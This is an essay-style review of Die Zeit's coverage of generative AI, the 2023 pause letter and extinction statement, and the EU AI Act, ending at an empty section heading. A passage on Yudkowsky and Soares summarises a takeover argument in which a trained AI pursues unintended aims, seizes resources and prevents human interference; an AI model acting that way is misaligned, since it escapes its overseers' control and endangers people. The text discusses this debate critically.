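# Die Zeit's coverage of generative AI, AI risk and EU regulation, 2023 to 2025

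## Die Zeit and the arrival of ChatGPT

Die Zeit is a German weekly newspaper that first appeared in Hamburg in 1946. It comes out on Thursdays and runs longer articles than a daily. Its politics are liberal, and some observers consider it centrist while others place it left of centre. Its print circulation was about 574,000 in 2020, and an estimate from the early 2010s put its readership at slightly more than two million. Zeit Online, the same publishing house's news site, has its own editorial staff. Worldcrunch's *DIE ZEIT*, a profile on a website that translated foreign journalism into English, places the weekly in Hamburg and Zeit Online in Berlin.

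Die Zeit covers artificial intelligence in four main formats. The Dossier section carries long reported features. German newspapers print many of their essays on technology in the Feuilleton, the culture and ideas section. Interviews appear as questions and answers, often at length, and news reports cover a single study or event.

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or sound on request. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, produces text and runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Both ideas reached a wide German public within about six months:

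- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Bialonski and Grieger (2023) described a free system with answers of unprecedented quality and millions of users within a very short time.
- 29 March 2023: the pause letter appears, an open letter that, as the German monthly Blätter recounted, asked for a six-month halt in AI development.
- May 2023: the extinction statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
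- 6 October 2023: Zeit Online reports on chatbots and human intuition.
- August 2024: the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, enters into force.
- August 2025: the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, begin to apply.
- 9 November 2025: Zeit Online publishes an article on young people who confide in chatbots.

Since 2017 Zeit Online has kept part of its journalism behind a paywall. Outside the paywall, its AI coverage is available mainly through English translations, which tend to be of interviews and essays, and through short notices that research institutes post when a journalist has consulted one of their staff. Dossier features and everyday news reports seldom appear in either. An account based on freely available sources therefore overrepresents interviews, and probably also scientists, since institutes publicise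 their own staff.

### The surge of 2023

*Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), a chart from Germany's federal agency for civic education, the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, shows how suddenly AI arrived as a subject in the German news. It gives the number of articles on AI in the 34 German print and online news outlets with the largest market shares, using figures from MeMo:KI, a media-monitoring project at the research centre Cais.

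| Period | Articles on AI per month |
|---|---|
| 2020 (average) | 108 |
| 2021 (average) | 122 |
| 2022 (average) | 113 |
| January 2023 | 365 |
| February 2023 | 552 |
| March 2023 | 500 |
| April 2023 | 576 |
| May 2023 | 674 |

The monthly number of press articles about AI had barely changed for three years, but by May 2023 it was six times the 2022 average. Most of the increase came before the pause letter, which appeared at the end of March. February's total was already nearly five times the 2022 average. ChatGPT drove this growth, and newsrooms were already writing about AI every day when the warnings came. The chart covers all kinds of AI and doesn't count outlets separately, so it shows the trend across the press but not how much Die Zeit itself published.

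### Whom the newspapers quoted

Critics of the press had long suspected that journalists let company founders dominate coverage of AI. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) tested that suspicion on ten German titles: Die Zeit, Bild, Die Welt, Der Spiegel, Stern, taz and four regional newspapers. Database restrictions kept out the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, two of the country's most influential dailies, which the paper lists as a limitation.

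They searched for articles on text-generating AI published between 1 November 2022 and 1 April 2024 and removed duplicates and irrelevant hits by hand. That left 905 articles, or 0.11 percent of everything the ten titles published in those seventeen months. Only 19 of the 905 date from November and December 2022, so the launch itself received little coverage before the surge in the new year.

Software then picked out every personal name, producing 10,422 hits in 851 articles. The researchers discarded companies, AI models and anyone the journalist had not quoted directly or indirectly. This left 1,247 appearances in 689 articles by people who had made at least one statement about language models. Elon Musk accounts for 33 of them and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for 32. They are exceptions, as 715 people appear exactly once.

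The count of who got to speak does not support the suspicion. Company representatives made 375 of the appearances (30.1 percent) and scientists 372 (29.8 percent). Politicians accounted for 12 percent, and education and culture for about 6 percent each. If scientists who work for organisations with interests of their own, such as Google DeepMind, are grouped with the companies, the company share rises to 34.4 percent and independent scientists account for 25.5 percent. Lüders and colleagues advise caution with this second comparison because they could not establish that all of those organisations were companies.

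The more original part of the study sorts speakers by expertise. People with *performative* expertise can build AI systems but may not be able to explain in detail how they work. *Epistemic* experts study how the systems work, what effects they have and what their limits are. *Evaluating* experts judge the consequences, and include ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and occasionally novelists. Everyone who only uses the technology or is affected by it counts as a "person concerned", such as a pupil with homework or a professor who drafts papers with ChatGPT.

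Among the roughly 730 speakers with some recognisable expertise, 41 percent were builders, about four in five of them from AI or software companies. Evaluating experts made up 25 percent and epistemic experts 20 percent. Many scientists appeared, but many of them spoke about what AI might do to society, and few independent speakers could explain whether and how the technology works.

Two features of the method weaken this result. First, a coder could infer a speaker's expertise from his position alone. In the researchers' own worked example, Altman counts as an expert in development because he runs OpenAI, although any attentive user could have made his remark, a warning on Twitter that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited". The share of builders therefore partly reflects who employs the speakers. Second, the two coders' agreement on expert status fell short of the usual threshold in the final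 check, and Lüders and colleagues accept that this permits only tentative conclusions.

In the first months, ordinary users dominated the mix of speakers. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, builders rose to 35 percent of the speakers and evaluating experts to 18 percent, while people concerned dropped to 15 percent. From July to September, evaluating experts overtook the builders, and the researchers know of no event that would explain this.

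Lüders and colleagues report only pooled figures for the ten titles, so none of these figures is a finding about Die Zeit itself. A weekly with long articles may well choose its sources differently from Bild or a regional daily, and pooling would hide the difference. The sample also consists of print titles, which leaves out Zeit Online. Identifying Die Zeit's own choices requires reading individual pieces.

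### What chatbots can do

Eva Wolfangel, a science journalist, told the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung in autumn 2023 that she had written her first articles on AI around 2012, long before ChatGPT. Her news report *The chatbot with a gut feeling* (Wolfangel, 2023), published by Zeit Online on 6 October 2023, presented a study of chatbots' intuition. According to the study, chatbots had until recently made the same mistakes as people, but new language models were now outperforming human intuition.

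The University of Stuttgart lists the report as a media appearance by its researcher Thilo Hagendorff, and the study is almost certainly his own. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) appeared in the journal Nature Computational Science.

Psychologists have a standard way of provoking these errors. They ask what a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is five cents. A system trained on human writing might be expected to make the same mistake. According to the paper's full title, language models did develop this human-like weakness, but ChatGPT no longer had it.

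That makes the headline slightly odd, because a chatbot that avoids the tempting answer has, if anything, stopped relying on intuition. "Outperforming human intuition" is fair if it refers to puzzles in which intuition misleads people, but it would be a much larger claim about the hunches of an experienced doctor or chess player. Read narrowly, the report has aged well. Models have since become far better at reasoning, and people can no longer learn much about the best ones from such puzzles.

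Wolfangel had also found what Lüders and colleagues would consider the scarcer kind of source. Hagendorff was a university researcher who was not selling a chatbot, and he was discussing how language models behave in tests.

### School after homework

Teachers encountered the technology sooner than people in most professions. In late 2023 or early 2024, roughly a year after ChatGPT's release, Martin Spiewak interviewed Hendrik Haverkamp for Die Zeit in *Mistakes are now corrected by AI*; the Goethe-Institut published the English version. Haverkamp taught German and physical education at a grammar school in Gütersloh, in western Germany, and coordinated its digital teaching. Die Zeit had interviewed him about the subject a year earlier, and Spiewak wanted to know how his predictions had turned out.

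Haverkamp said a good deal had changed. Marking one set of German exams for a year-10 class used to take him up to six hours. AI now checked spelling and grammar and made a first assessment of structure and content. It would also suggest a grade if he entered the requirements, but he made the decision. He estimated that ChatGPT had affected the work of 80 percent of his colleagues and 90 percent of pupils. Spiewak cited surveys that put the figure for pupils at 70 percent.

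The school had replaced traditional homework with periods of independent study at home, and pupils kept a record of this work. In long projects in the senior years, they could use AI if they marked the passages it had helped to write. For exams, Haverkamp wanted what he called the calculator moment, with one part done without aids, as in a mathematics test, and another done with ChatGPT. Teachers would grade the process as well as the product, including how well a pupil questioned ChatGPT.

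Haverkamp did not think that knowledge was losing its value, because pupils need it to ask a sensible question and to judge the answer. He had also noticed that AI improved the work of very good pupils and did less for weak ones, who tended to copy and paste. This counts against his hope that software will give every child individual attention. Spiewak pressed him on that hope, remarking that people had often promised personalised teaching through technology. Haverkamp replied that now it could work, and cited fiete.ai, a feedback program he had developed with a programmer. 6,000 teachers had signed up for it.

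His evidence comes from one unusual school, which had emphasised digital teaching for twenty years. The interview also makes clear that he had a product to recommend. Other researchers treated the end of homework as an open question. In *Das Ende der Hausaufgaben?*, Kohler, Mozer and Katenbrink (2024) examined how important teachers thought ChatGPT was for the homework they set. A companion article in the same journal issue examined pupils, and its title quotes one who thought using ChatGPT was actually like copying.

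Haverkamp trusted the senior projects partly because their topics were often so specialised that AI was not much help. That reason no longer holds, because by 2026 the leading models could work on research problems in mathematics and the sciences, and a school project is well within their range. His remaining safeguard is that teachers know their pupils and follow the work as it develops.

### Confidences

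The MIT researcher Nataliya Kosmyna objected to the calculator comparison in Die Zeit. The Swiss journalists Schnydrig and Schuppisser quote her as telling the newspaper that nobody talks to a calculator about feelings, but people do talk to AI about them. Her objection is a good one, because Haverkamp's proposal treats ChatGPT only as an aid that a school can permit for one half of an exam and forbid for the other. Exam rules do not address the different relationship a pupil has with ChatGPT when they also confide in it at night.

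Zeit Online published an article on 9 November 2025 under a headline that translates as "Even the makers don't know how their chatbot reacts". According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's notice of the article, *Sogar die Macher wissen nicht, wie ihr Chatbot reagiert* (2025), the journalist drew on Mengchen Dong, a postdoctoral researcher at the institute who studies how chatbots change the relationship between people and machines. Dong observed that young people increasingly bring very private and distressing matters to AI, not least because it is available around the clock. She warned against emotional attachment and saw a risk that a chatbot would reinforce negative feelings when it should point the user to help or end the conversation.

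Dong was describing a danger, and the notice gives no figures on how often it occurs. In 2023 the pause letter had warned that the race to build ever more powerful AI was producing systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. Two and a half years later, Zeit Online's headline applied much the same idea to a teenager using a phone.

### "Delve" in the Feuilleton

In his interview on spoken language, Lenz Jacobsen asks what chatbots do to people who may never use them. Worldcrunch published it in English, undated, as *Do you speak ChatGPTese?* The interview is probably from 2025, since the first version of the study it discusses came out in September 2024 and Worldcrunch's author page lists it above Jacobsen's article on Elon Musk's raised arm, which was in January 2025. Jacobsen had by then joined the political Feuilleton of Die Zeit, and his questions go well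 beyond the study's data.

He spoke to Hiromu Yakura and Ezequiel Lopez-Lopez, who work at the same Max Planck Institute as Dong. Yakura had read that scientists had been writing "delve into" more often since ChatGPT appeared, because the chatbot overuses the phrase. He then caught himself saying it, was embarrassed, and wanted to know whether he was the only one.

The first version of the study, *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), used transcripts of about 280,000 videos from more than 20,000 academic YouTube channels. The researchers tested whether trends in word frequency changed after ChatGPT's release, and whether the words that changed were the ones ChatGPT uses unusually often. The second test matters because vocabulary also changes for other reasons. By the time of the interview, the team had 360,000 videos and 771,000 podcast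 episodes. Yakura told Jacobsen that the use of "delve" had risen by 50 percent a year, and that "comprehend", "underscore" and "swift" had also increased sharply. The effect appeared in podcasts on business, education and even religion, and only sports podcasts showed no change.

Podcasts improve the evidence because conversation is a better test than a lecture of whether the words have entered people's speech. An academic may read a lecture from a script that ChatGPT helped to write.

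Jacobsen objected that language always changes and that the pandemic had left words behind too. Lopez-Lopez answered that the pandemic brought nouns for new things, such as "lockdown", whereas ChatGPT alters adjectives, adverbs and connectors, the framework of speech. (Three of the four words Yakura had named are verbs, so the distinction is less clear than Lopez-Lopez suggested.) Jacobsen asked whether the companies could simply correct the habit. Yakura said that OpenAI was already trying to, and that people might start avoiding "delve" so as not to sound like a chatbot, which would bring some variety back. Jacobsen also recalled the fear that voice assistants like Siri would turn their owners into little dictators, which had not come true. Yakura replied that this time there are measurements, and that people now hold whole conversations with the machine and share their emotions with it.

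The two researchers worried about a feedback loop in which people copy the chatbot, their language becomes more uniform, and the next models learn from that language and produce even narrower output. Lopez-Lopez added that a handful of companies have the power to start this loop, and Yakura thought that a hostile institution could use it to steer public debate. Lopez-Lopez conceded that these concerns go far beyond their evidence, since so far they had only measured how often people use certain words. The study also concerns English, and many scientists are not comfortable in English and rely on ChatGPT for help with it. The translated interview does not discuss German, the language of Die Zeit's readers.

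Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation* brought the same findings to American readers. In Die Zeit, Jacobsen used the Feuilleton for its intended purpose by arguing with the researchers about what their result meant for culture and power.

Later evidence supports part of their concern. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study of scientific journals, local news and social media, which found that the diversity of writing styles dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release. This tests the worry about uniformity more directly than counts of "delve" do, because the researchers measured variety itself. They measured it only in writing, though, and it is harder to measure whether people also have fewer ideas when their sentences become more alike.

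## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the debate on existential risk

The warnings of spring 2023 reached the public in two short documents that are easy to confuse. The signatories of the pause letter asked AI companies to stop one kind of work for six months, while the extinction statement, released two months later, contained no request to stop any work. This difference explains much about who signed which document, and about the arguments that Die Zeit's Jakob von Lindern took up in 2025.

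### A pause of six months

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the pause letter two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, which would require systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signatories also called for new regulators, oversight of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic material, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

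The signatories began with immediate concerns, asking whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and whether people should automate away even fulfilling jobs. They then turned to the more remote prospects of nonhuman minds replacing humanity and of losing control of civilisation. They also cited OpenAI's own statement that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might need to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories agreed and said that point had come.

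On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Musk and Wozniak. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. By 31 March the letter had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The article mainly reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it.

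The most common objection was that talk of AI escaping human control drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and false information. The signatories could partly answer that the letter's first question was about propaganda, and that audits, watermarks and liability would help against present harms. But their central demand, a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, applied only to systems that did not yet exist and would have done nothing for people whom existing programs had treated unfairly.

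Other critics suspected commercial motives. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2018 and registered a company called X.AI on 9 March 2023, about three weeks before the letter appeared. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability and Conjecture, had also signed. The suspicion had some basis, because the pause covered only systems stronger than GPT-4, and a newcomer could have spent the six months catching up while OpenAI paused. But Bengio and Russell were university researchers with no rival chatbot to sell. Critics also overstated Musk's influence over the institute at first. Reuters corrected its story to say that his foundation was a major donor, not the primary one.

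Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who had been writing about dangerous AI for two decades, refused to sign for the opposite reason. He wrote in TIME on the day the letter appeared that it understated the danger and asked for too little. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none. But he thought the key issue was what would happen once AI became smarter than people, not when it reached "human-competitive" intelligence, the letter's term. He argued that nobody could calculate in advance where the decisive thresholds lay, so a lab might cross one without noticing. If he was right, six months would not be enough, because a fixed pause helps only if researchers know roughly what they have to finish before it ends.

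### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, reduced the warning to a single sentence. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, states that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence does not specify how likely extinction is, how it would happen or how to prevent it.

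Because the statement was so short, it could be signed by people who would probably not have signed a demand to stop their own work. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio also signed. They had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed when the article was published.

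Critics could not accuse Altman of trying to hold back the market leader, since he ran it. Their objection about commercial interests was instead that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful a product is, and that large companies can bear strict rules more easily than small ones. This is a fair reason to be wary of the executives' signatures, but it does not explain why Hinton and Bengio signed. It also does not show that the warning is false, because a company can profit from a real danger.

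The complaint about present harms applies more strongly to this statement, which is only about extinction, than to the pause letter, which at least mentioned propaganda and jobs. The statement's defenders can point out that governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war while also dealing with everyday problems. Whether governments would do the same with AI depended on how they used the statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in September 2023.

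### Die Zeit and the warnings

Die Zeit's and Zeit Online's first news reports and commentaries on the two documents are hard to find outside the paywall, and the pooled figures from Lüders and colleagues cannot replace them. It is therefore unclear whether the newspaper reported the warnings neutrally, endorsed them or disputed them in 2023.

Die Zeit's later treatment of the subject is easier to judge because of von Lindern's article on Meta and Yudkowsky. Worldcrunch published the English version undated, but von Lindern was writing in the week of 22 September 2025. He places Meta's Connect conference, which opened on 17 September, in the previous week, and describes Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September, as newly published. The translation identifies him as a member of Die Zeit's digital department but does not indicate whether the original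 ran in print or online.

Von Lindern studied economics and political science in Cologne and Istanbul and trained at the Cologne School of Journalism, which he later helped run and where he was responsible for digital education. As a freelancer he wrote for the business daily Handelsblatt and the technology magazine t3n, mostly about how the internet is changing the world. According to his biography on Worldcrunch, he has been with Die Zeit since March 2025, so his doubts about extinction are poor evidence that the newspaper had held this position since 2023.

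### Smart glasses first

The article opens with a story about von Lindern's colleague Henrik Oerding, who heard a German song in the press lounge at the conference in California. The song was apparently generated by AI and had a title that sounded pornographic. Oerding identified it with a music-recognition app and sent the link to the department's chat, where von Lindern replied with an exploding-head emoji. Von Lindern found it funny that the song was on the playlist of a company notorious for deleting images of nipples from its platforms.

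He then argues that Meta should be taken seriously. Its language model, Llama, had fallen behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and many in the industry considered the company second-tier. Von Lindern agrees that it is second-tier in the race towards superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, which he calls "fabled" and says may or may not ever be built. But he puts Meta at the forefront in imagining how people might use AI every day. One of its new models of glasses has a tiny display that can show subtitles during a conversation. The wearer controls it with a wristband that detects the electrical signals of contracting muscles. Von Lindern considers the wristband far less invasive than a brain chip.

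He argues for the glasses on practical grounds, saying that an assistant has to know a person's surroundings to be really useful and that people need a way to control it without talking all the time. He suspects that some of these ideas may one day be as common as smartphones, and admits he is a little jealous that Oerding had already tried them. He also asks whether people really want to send everything they see to an American company's servers, but leaves the question unanswered. He does not mention the people in the camera's view, who have not chosen to wear the glasses and may not know that a camera is pointing at them.

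### Then extinction

The second half covers the fear that AI could soon develop superhuman abilities and use them to harm or even annihilate humanity. Von Lindern notes that AI researchers had discussed versions of this idea for decades before it returned to mainstream debate with ChatGPT. He attributes much of the renewed attention to Yudkowsky and explains why the industry listens to him: Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a conference on superintelligent machines, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and Altman credits him as a major influence.

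Von Lindern adds that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Shane Legg, and that the two went on to found DeepMind. This seems to be a mistake, perhaps in translation, because Hassabis and Legg already knew each other from University College London. In the usual account, Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, who then invested in their company. Either version supports von Lindern's point about Yudkowsky's influence, but von Lindern underplays how strange it is that a man who now expects AI to kill everyone helped to inspire the people building it.

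Yudkowsky wrote the book with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Early in his career Yudkowsky tried to work out how to build safe AI, but he has since concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI will kill us. Von Lindern explains that the two expect machines to pursue strange, incomprehensible priorities until humanity is extinct, but not to hate people.

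The argument starts with how AI models are trained. Developers adjust a model until it performs well in training rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and good performance does not prove that it has the aims they intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and materials and without interference from people. A machine much more capable than its makers could obtain those resources and prevent that interference, and humanity would die as a side effect. On this view, there would also be no second attempt, because the people who made the mistake would be dead.

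Von Lindern has had long conversations over the years with people who hold such fears, including Yudkowsky, but says these "doomers", as others often call them, have not really persuaded him. He leans towards Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology". They think AI can reshape society as the steam engine and electricity did, but do not see it as an alien, superintelligent form of life. They expect the change to take decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly, which would give people time to notice problems and make rules.

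He then admits that he has only skimmed the new book. He writes that it may still win him over, and that this would be a scary day.

Die Zeit's writer disputed the warning but did not refute it. He states a preference and names two researchers who share it, but he quotes nothing from his conversations with Yudkowsky, which might have shown where they disagree. The book's title is a conditional, and most of his doubts concern its first half, whether anyone will build a superintelligence. If nobody ever does, Yudkowsky's prediction will never be tested. The steam engine reveals little about what would happen if somebody did, because it had no aims of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is about time, but it would fail if a single system could do great damage before most organisations had adopted it.

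The pairing of the two subjects works better than the rebuttal. Critics in 2023 had complained that talk of extinction crowded out discussion of present harms. Von Lindern starts with a product that people could soon buy and the privacy question it raises, then turns to extinction. But he treats both lightly, and he answers the question about the servers no more fully than the one about survival.

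### What had changed since 2023

Yudkowsky's views had hardly changed since he argued in TIME that the danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people, and the book carries that argument to its conclusion. His role in the debate had changed more. In March 2023 he dissented from the pause letter because he found it too weak, while the best-known names signed it. In von Lindern's article he is the main representative of the fear, and Hinton and Bengio are not mentioned. This makes the warning easier to dismiss. A reader who knew the debate only from this article could take extinction for the obsession of one influential outsider, although Hinton and Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for neural networks, had publicly ranked it with nuclear war.

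A few weeks later, both of them signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute published it in October 2025. The Decoder, a German technology site, listed Wozniak, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan among the signatories. Bengio wanted new systems to be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. Russell described the appeal as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. His reading is mild for a text that uses the word "prohibition", though the attached condition supports it. The new appeal also left out the six-month limit that Yudkowsky had criticised in the pause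 letter.

By December, sceptics were replying in more detail than von Lindern had. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reassessed Yudkowsky and Soares's book together with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. He read both as claiming that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. For the book, that summary merges a claim about what a superintelligence would do with a claim about how soon somebody will build it. Von Lindern mainly doubted the claim about timing.

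## The EU AI Act, from negotiation to implementation

The 2023 signatories wanted governments to act on AI, and the EU was already working on a law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft covered particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. A chatbot that can write both a school essay and a phishing email did not fit that scheme, and some of the hardest arguments of 2023 were about whether to regulate the models themselves.

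Die Zeit's and Zeit Online's articles about the Act from 2023 to 2025 are also hard to find outside the paywall. It is therefore unclear whether the newspaper objected most to weak protection of rights, the burden on European companies, or too little control of the strongest models, and how it judged the German government's resistance to binding rules in November 2023. The best evidence is a study of the German press that includes both the weekly and the news site, and an article that Die Zeit published in June 2026.

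### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and bans some uses. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* explains that companies may sell high-risk systems, which can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, if the systems meet certain requirements. Where the main risk is that people don't know they are dealing with AI, the provider has to tell them.

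The banned uses include AI that manipulates people or exploits their weaknesses, and social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating those with low scores worse. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the political agreement, also lists limits on police use of biometric identification, such as face recognition. The highest fines in the agreement were €35 million or 7 percent of a company's global turnover.

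The Act sets two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models. All providers must meet documentation and transparency requirements, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the strongest models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This upper tier is the part of the law closest to the fears behind the extinction statement. Unlike the pause letter's proposal, it lets companies keep training stronger models as long as they manage the danger.

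Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved* (Meyer, 2024) reported 523 votes to 46 for the final text. The dates up to August 2024 in this table come from Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German network of AI experts, and the later ones come from Schöbel's *Die KI-VO im Omnibus* (2026).

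| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and the member states reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The bans begin to apply, as does a duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with |
| August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |

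In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to *EU AI Act omnibus reprieve comes with new teeth* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Berlin's late resistance

In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, the German, French and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models, as the large models behind chatbots were then called. They wanted the companies to follow codes of conduct instead. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, argued that the EU should regulate applications and not the technology itself if Europe was to compete. The case for binding rules was that a fault in one large model spreads to every product other firms build on it, and that those firms usually can't inspect or repair the model.

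The three governments' resistance did not keep binding rules out of the agreement. At a press briefing in January 2024, transcribed by the Science Media Center (2024), the law professor Philipp Hacker said that it had very probably failed, and he welcomed that. He thought the text was far from perfect but better than no regulation. His first reason was that it set minimum rules for foundation models, which he considered narrowly tailored.

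German industry was divided over the agreement on the AI Act. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, called it a success for show at the expense of business and society. It objected mainly to the rules on generative AI, which it said went too far and interfered deeply with the technology. Three days later, Aleph Alpha (2023), a Heidelberg company that developed its own language models, "moderately" welcomed the agreement. It thought late changes would probably prevent overregulation in some areas, but warned that rules stricter than those elsewhere could put Europe at a disadvantage. A newspaper that quoted only Bitkom would have missed that one of Germany's best-known AI developers was less hostile to the agreement.

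The objection about rights concerned face recognition more than chatbots. Parliament's June 2023 position would have banned all live face recognition in public places, whereas the December agreement allows the police to use it in certain cases. Supporters of the exceptions cited terrorist threats and searches for missing people. Opponents answered that cameras have to scan everybody who walks past in order to identify one suspect.

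### Nine outlets in the first year of ChatGPT

In *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs*, Grittmann, Brink and Kann (2025) examined German media coverage of AI from 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2023. They included print and online articles from Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Der Spiegel, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Die Welt and Focus, which they chose because Germans place particular trust in them. They added tagesschau.de, the public broadcaster's news site, for its reach, and the Frankfurter Rundschau and taz to cover a wider political range.

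The three researchers searched headlines and opening paragraphs for terms connected with AI and kept the 2,217 articles that devoted at least a third of their length to the subject. Coders recorded the topics by hand, and software counted how often people and organisations from business, politics, science and civil society appeared. The team then gathered 600 articles that touched on social justice and read some of them closely, adding more until they found nothing new. They also read 69 publications by civil-society organisations and 18 by federal ministries to compare the press with the debate outside it.

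They define social justice broadly, to include jobs and income, control over data, copyright, discrimination, working conditions in poorer countries and the resources AI consumes. About one article in four touched on at least one of these questions, but most of those did so only superficially or in a few keywords. The replacement of human workers came up most often, while sustainability and global justice hardly appeared.

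In *Studie zur Berichterstattung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the Otto Brenner Stiftung's press release on the study, Brink said that coverage of the possibility of regulating AI politically was especially shallow. Articles seldom examined proposals for reducing the inequalities they mentioned. Kann added that some coverage presented the development of AI as inevitable and rarely questioned the commercial decisions behind it. The shallow coverage of regulation and the presentation of AI as inevitable are connected, because readers who think nobody can steer a technology have little reason to care about the laws governing it.

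The study ends nine days before the political agreement, so it doesn't show how newspapers covered the agreement, the final vote or the first duties. That only partly excuses the press, because journalists already had plenty to explain by the end of November 2023. Parliament had adopted a detailed position, and three large member states had challenged a central part of the law. But the researchers looked most closely at articles that raised questions of justice, so their close reading may have missed reports on the Brussels negotiations that explained the rules well without touching on inequality.

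Product launches, appointments, company decisions and markets dominated the coverage as a whole, and AI companies were far more visible than scientists, politicians or civil society. Grittmann and colleagues' software counted mentions, so a report on a new OpenAI product added to the business total even if it quoted nobody from the company. Lüders and colleagues looked at who spoke, and found company representatives and scientists speaking about equally often. The two results can both be true of the same newspaper if it writes about companies and asks scientists for comment.

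The Otto Brenner Stiftung, which sponsored the study, is the research foundation of IG Metall, Germany's metalworkers' union, and names social justice as its aim. The sponsor's viewpoint is no reason to distrust the counts, because the researchers document their selection and tested the reliability of their coding. It matters more for the verdict, since someone who expects a business section to report on products and share prices will find the same numbers less troubling.

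All nine outlets, including Die Zeit, dealt with questions of justice. The average of one in four is still a poor estimate for Die Zeit, because taz reached almost 45 percent, so some of the others must be below the average. The criticism of shallowness is also hard to apply to Die Zeit. The newspaper has room to explain how a rule would work, unlike a short item on tagesschau.de, but its journalists may not have used that room for the AI Act.

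In August 2025 the left-wing daily Junge Welt printed *Neue EU-Regeln für KI treten in Kraft* (2025), a few lines from the news agency dpa on the new duties for general-purpose models. According to the notice, developers must report the sources of their training data and whether they collected web pages automatically, a requirement meant to strengthen copyright. The notice does not mention the second tier of duties for the strongest models. It also reverses the dates for checks, putting those on existing models in August 2026 and those on new models a year later. The Act gives the extra year to models that were already on the market.

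### Postponement and the TÜV

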